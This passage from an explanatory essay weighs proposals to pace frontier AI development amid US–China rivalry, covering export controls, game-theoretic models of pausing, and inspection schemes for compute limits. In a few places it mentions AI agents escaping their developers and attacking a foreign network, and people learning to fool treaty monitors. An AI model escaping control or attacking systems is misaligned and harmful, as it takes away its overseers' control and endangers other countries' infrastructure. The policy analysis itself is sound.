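Amodei's plan also calls for an end to distillation, which complicates the plan. A Chinese company that can no longer copy American models falls further behind, but it also depends on them less, so it has less reason to slow down when American developers do. Anthropic says early evidence suggests its new defences have cut the data that distillers collect by 90 to 99%. If that reduction lasts, the American lead should grow, but American developers could no longer count on their rivals slowing down with them. It may not last, because anyone who uses a model as a coding agent can still see and record what it does.

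Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, thinks the United States could afford to lose some of its lead in models because it has about nine times China's compute. By Parrack's estimate, a leading American laboratory has about 3.5 times as much compute as a Chinese one, which would make its research about 1.9 times as fast if their models were equally good. It could therefore fall level and pull ahead again. The United States could also run far more copies of its models. If China spent half its compute on research and the United States matched that amount, the ratio of what was left would be

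(9 − 0.5) ÷ (1 − 0.5) = 17

This is the best answer to the fear that a slowdown would hand China a permanent lead. But it requires the chip controls to keep working, and the estimate of research speed is rough. Parrack adds that any lead is illusory if China can steal the weights, and that a slower pace would give laboratories time to improve their security. Racing also causes setbacks, and OpenAI has already lost weeks or months to failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release.

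### When is a lead large enough?

Qian asked people in Washington how far ahead the United States would have to be before it could slow down, and nobody had a clear answer. Amodei's advice to keep the lead "as large as possible" doesn't specify a size either. Qian expects that whatever gap the benchmarks show, fears about China's electricity, talent or factories will make "get ahead first" a permanent argument against regulation. The record supports this, since the United States has led for years and still has no federal law that slows a developer down.

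Amodei's November essay is a partial reply, because in it he asks Congress to act now. thezvi summarises his position as being that the United States already leads by enough to take reasonable precautions. Congress could go further and set a numerical threshold, for example by applying a speed limit whenever official tests put China more than six months behind. But measured gaps jump with every major release, and Nathan Lambert argues in ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk* that nobody can measure the frontier at all. A fixed date or compute limit would be harder to dispute.

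Brookings objects that the controls make less sense if superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, is not near. An eight-month lead could be decisive if superintelligence arrived during it. If AI improves gradually over decades, the United States would have to renew its lead indefinitely while the controls kept encouraging China to build its own chips. AI progress in 2026 has weakened this objection but not refuted it. More than 1,300 employees of American frontier companies have signed a letter asking their government to support an international effort to develop ways of pacing automated AI research. Fist and Khan, in *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?*, recommend starting with steps that would do little harm if the fears proved exaggerated.

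Almost everyone in this dispute has money at stake. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepts that Amodei is sincere but notes that all the proposals benefit Anthropic, which was then leading the race and preparing to go public. They would make competitors adopt practices that Anthropic already follows, and export controls also weaken its Chinese competitors. On the other side, The New Indian Express reports that the heads of Meta, Nvidia and SpaceXAI telephoned Trump in August and stopped a proposed self-regulatory body, arguing that it would entrench the three leading laboratories.

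For years, companies have used rivalry with China to oppose regulation. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* reports that Mark Zuckerberg told the Senate in 2018 that limits on face recognition would put American companies behind Chinese ones. These interests are a reason to check the arguments, but both sides have them, so they can't show which side is right.

### Does denial make an agreement less likely?

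*The Manhattan Trap* (2025) argues that a race to superintelligence is a "trust dilemma". If building it could start a war or produce a system nobody controls, the United States and China would both prefer that neither built it. Each would still race if it expected the other to. The following payoffs to one country illustrate this, with higher numbers better:

| | Rival pauses | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
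| Country pauses | 4 | 1 |
| Country races | 3 | 2 |

If a country thinks its rival will pause with probability p, it does better to pause when

4p + 1(1 − p) > 3p + 2(1 − p), which gives p > ½

Controls can change the payoff from pausing alone, which was 1. A country with a long lead loses less by pausing alone. If its payoff rises to 1.5, it should pause when p is above a third. A country already behind may lose more. If its payoff falls to 0, it should pause only when p is above two-thirds. In this example, controls make the United States more willing to pause and China less willing, which is roughly what both sides of the argument claim.

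The New Indian Express describes a similar model by researchers at KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute. In one of its outcomes, the leader pauses while the follower races to catch up. This ends when the follower raises its own estimate of the harm a catastrophe would do, not when its chip supply falls. By that reasoning, sharing evidence of dangerous incidents with Beijing might achieve more than another round of controls.

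Anthropic replies that talks with China are most likely to succeed when the United States has a large lead. The record so far does not clearly support either view. The two governments have kept talking while the controls were in force, but have agreed on very little:

- In 2024 they held their first official dialogue on AI, according to NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower*.
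- In November 2024 they agreed not to delegate decisions about nuclear weapons to AI.
- In 2026 the US Treasury and Chinese economic planners discussed financial stability and misuse by hostile groups, as The Korea Times' *AI race needs a brake pedal* (2026) reports.
- Around President Xi Jinping's visit to Washington in September 2026, the White House took steps to set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents.

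The hotline could prevent a dangerous misunderstanding. For example, if an American company's escaped agents attacked a Chinese network, the hotline could help keep Beijing from mistaking the attack for a deliberate one. It doesn't limit what either country may build.

Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, argue that China will not accept a deal that keeps it permanently in second place. They want Washington to use the threat of trade restrictions to get a deal that binds both countries. They would bargain with restrictions, whereas Amodei wants to seek China's cooperation while "holding the line on export controls". Washington cannot easily do both, because the threat works only if China can avoid the restrictions by agreeing to a deal. China can also threaten to withhold rare earths, which American weapons makers need. Its reluctance to let in Nvidia's H200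 chips suggests that an offer of more chips would tempt it less than it once might have.

According to TechRadar's *Anthropic CEO calls for pacing AI frontier model development*, Amodei's essay describes four levels of possible agreement with China, from a ban on using AI to make biological weapons up to a full pause, which he considers unlikely. The level just below the pause is a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, which Amodei compares to the Cold War treaties that capped American and Soviet missiles. The New Indian Express objects that satellites could count missiles, but a data centre training its own successor looks the same from outside as one answering questions about recipes. The 1963 nuclear test ban similarly left out underground tests because other countries could not detect them from a distance.

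### A limit on large training runs

Governments could more easily verify a limit on compute. Barnett describes an agreement that would ban training runs above a set number of operations. Each country would move its large groups of AI chips into monitored data centres and track new chips from the factory. Devices there would check that nobody was using the chips for a banned run, and other countries would inspect the arrangements. People could keep using existing models.

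Better algorithms would steadily undermine such a limit. Suppose that a dangerous model takes 100,000 chips to train today and that the compute required falls by a factor of g each year. The same training would fit on 100 chips, few enough to hide in an ordinary building, after

ln 1,000 ÷ ln g years

That is 6.3 years if g is 3, 3 years if g is 10, and 1.7 years if g is 60. Barnett therefore expects that governments would also have to restrict some AI research to hold back progress for more than a few months. Inspectors could interview the fairly small number of people able to advance the frontier, but interviews would work much less well once AI could do the research itself.

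Barnett's main concern is that governments could lose the option of restraint before they decide whether to use it. Some of the ways this could happen are much harder to undo than others:

| How hard to reverse | What could happen |
|---|---|
| Reversible | Countries refuse inspection, AI companies gain political influence, or someone learns to fool the monitors |
| Difficult | Chips spread to unknown places, developers learn to train across many small sites, or economies come to depend on AI |
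| Almost impossible | Algorithms become much more efficient, or someone trains or releases a catastrophically dangerous model |

Export controls help inspectors by keeping more of the world's chips in a few known data centres, but they also encourage smuggling, which leaves no reliable records of where the chips went. If the controls also lead China to build a complete supply chain of its own, inspectors will need access to many more factories.

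Belfield proposes building the institutions gradually. The national AI safety institutes would develop common tests and safeguards, and their cooperation would grow into an International AI Agency modelled on the nuclear inspectorate. The agency would both promote access to AI and check for misuse. Every advanced chip would have a unique ID and be listed in a register, with random audits and on-chip monitoring added later. Countries that took part would be rewarded with access to chips, so a Gulf state would have a stronger reason to join than China, which makes some of its own.

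Toda Peace Institute's *the limits of a coalition of democracies* proposes giving the authority to certify or restrict dangerous systems to a body that works with the United Nations and has legitimacy beyond any one coalition. Beijing might accept such a body more easily than inspectors from an American-led group, but a slow negotiation among nearly 200 governments could use up the time that Barnett wants to save.

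### What inspectors could check

Belfield describes a way to audit a data centre without seeing its customers' work. An inspector sends mathematical challenges to randomly chosen chips. A chip that fails to answer in time may be busy with a training run that nobody declared. If a fraction f of the chips are secretly busy, the chance of catching at least one in n checks is

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

If 1% of the chips were secretly in use, 300 checks would have about a 95% chance of finding at least one of them. The method works only on chips the inspector knows about. To find others, governments would have to look for unexplained purchases, power use and construction.

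Outside checks are especially important in a country without independent courts or a free press. If an American company broke an agreement, an employee might tell a journalist, or a rival might sue. A Chinese engineer who exposed a secret state project would probably go to prison. Beijing's promises are therefore credible mainly where outsiders can check them or where it has its own reasons to keep them. It would not want terrorists to make biological weapons or its own AI agents to escape, so agreements on these need less inspection than agreements to limit training.

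| Promise | What inspectors could check | What they would have to trust |
|---|---|---|
| No training above a limit | Declared data centres, chip registers, power use | That there are no hidden or military sites |
| No research that undermines the limit | Interviews with known researchers | That there is no secret programme |
| Deletion of a dangerous model | Very little | That no copy remains |
| Reports of serious incidents | Incidents that affect other countries | Reports of incidents at home |
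| No use of AI against critics | Very little without access to police systems | Almost everything |

The United States would face some of the same doubts. It has military data centres that it would not want Chinese inspectors to enter, and its courts did not stop a president from leaving the nuclear agreement with Iran. Barnett suggests that, as a last resort, countries that trust neither each other nor the monitoring devices could switch off their AI chips and let the rival's inspectors confirm that the machines have no power. That would be much easier to verify than a speed limit, but hospitals and businesses in both countries would lose the use of those chips.
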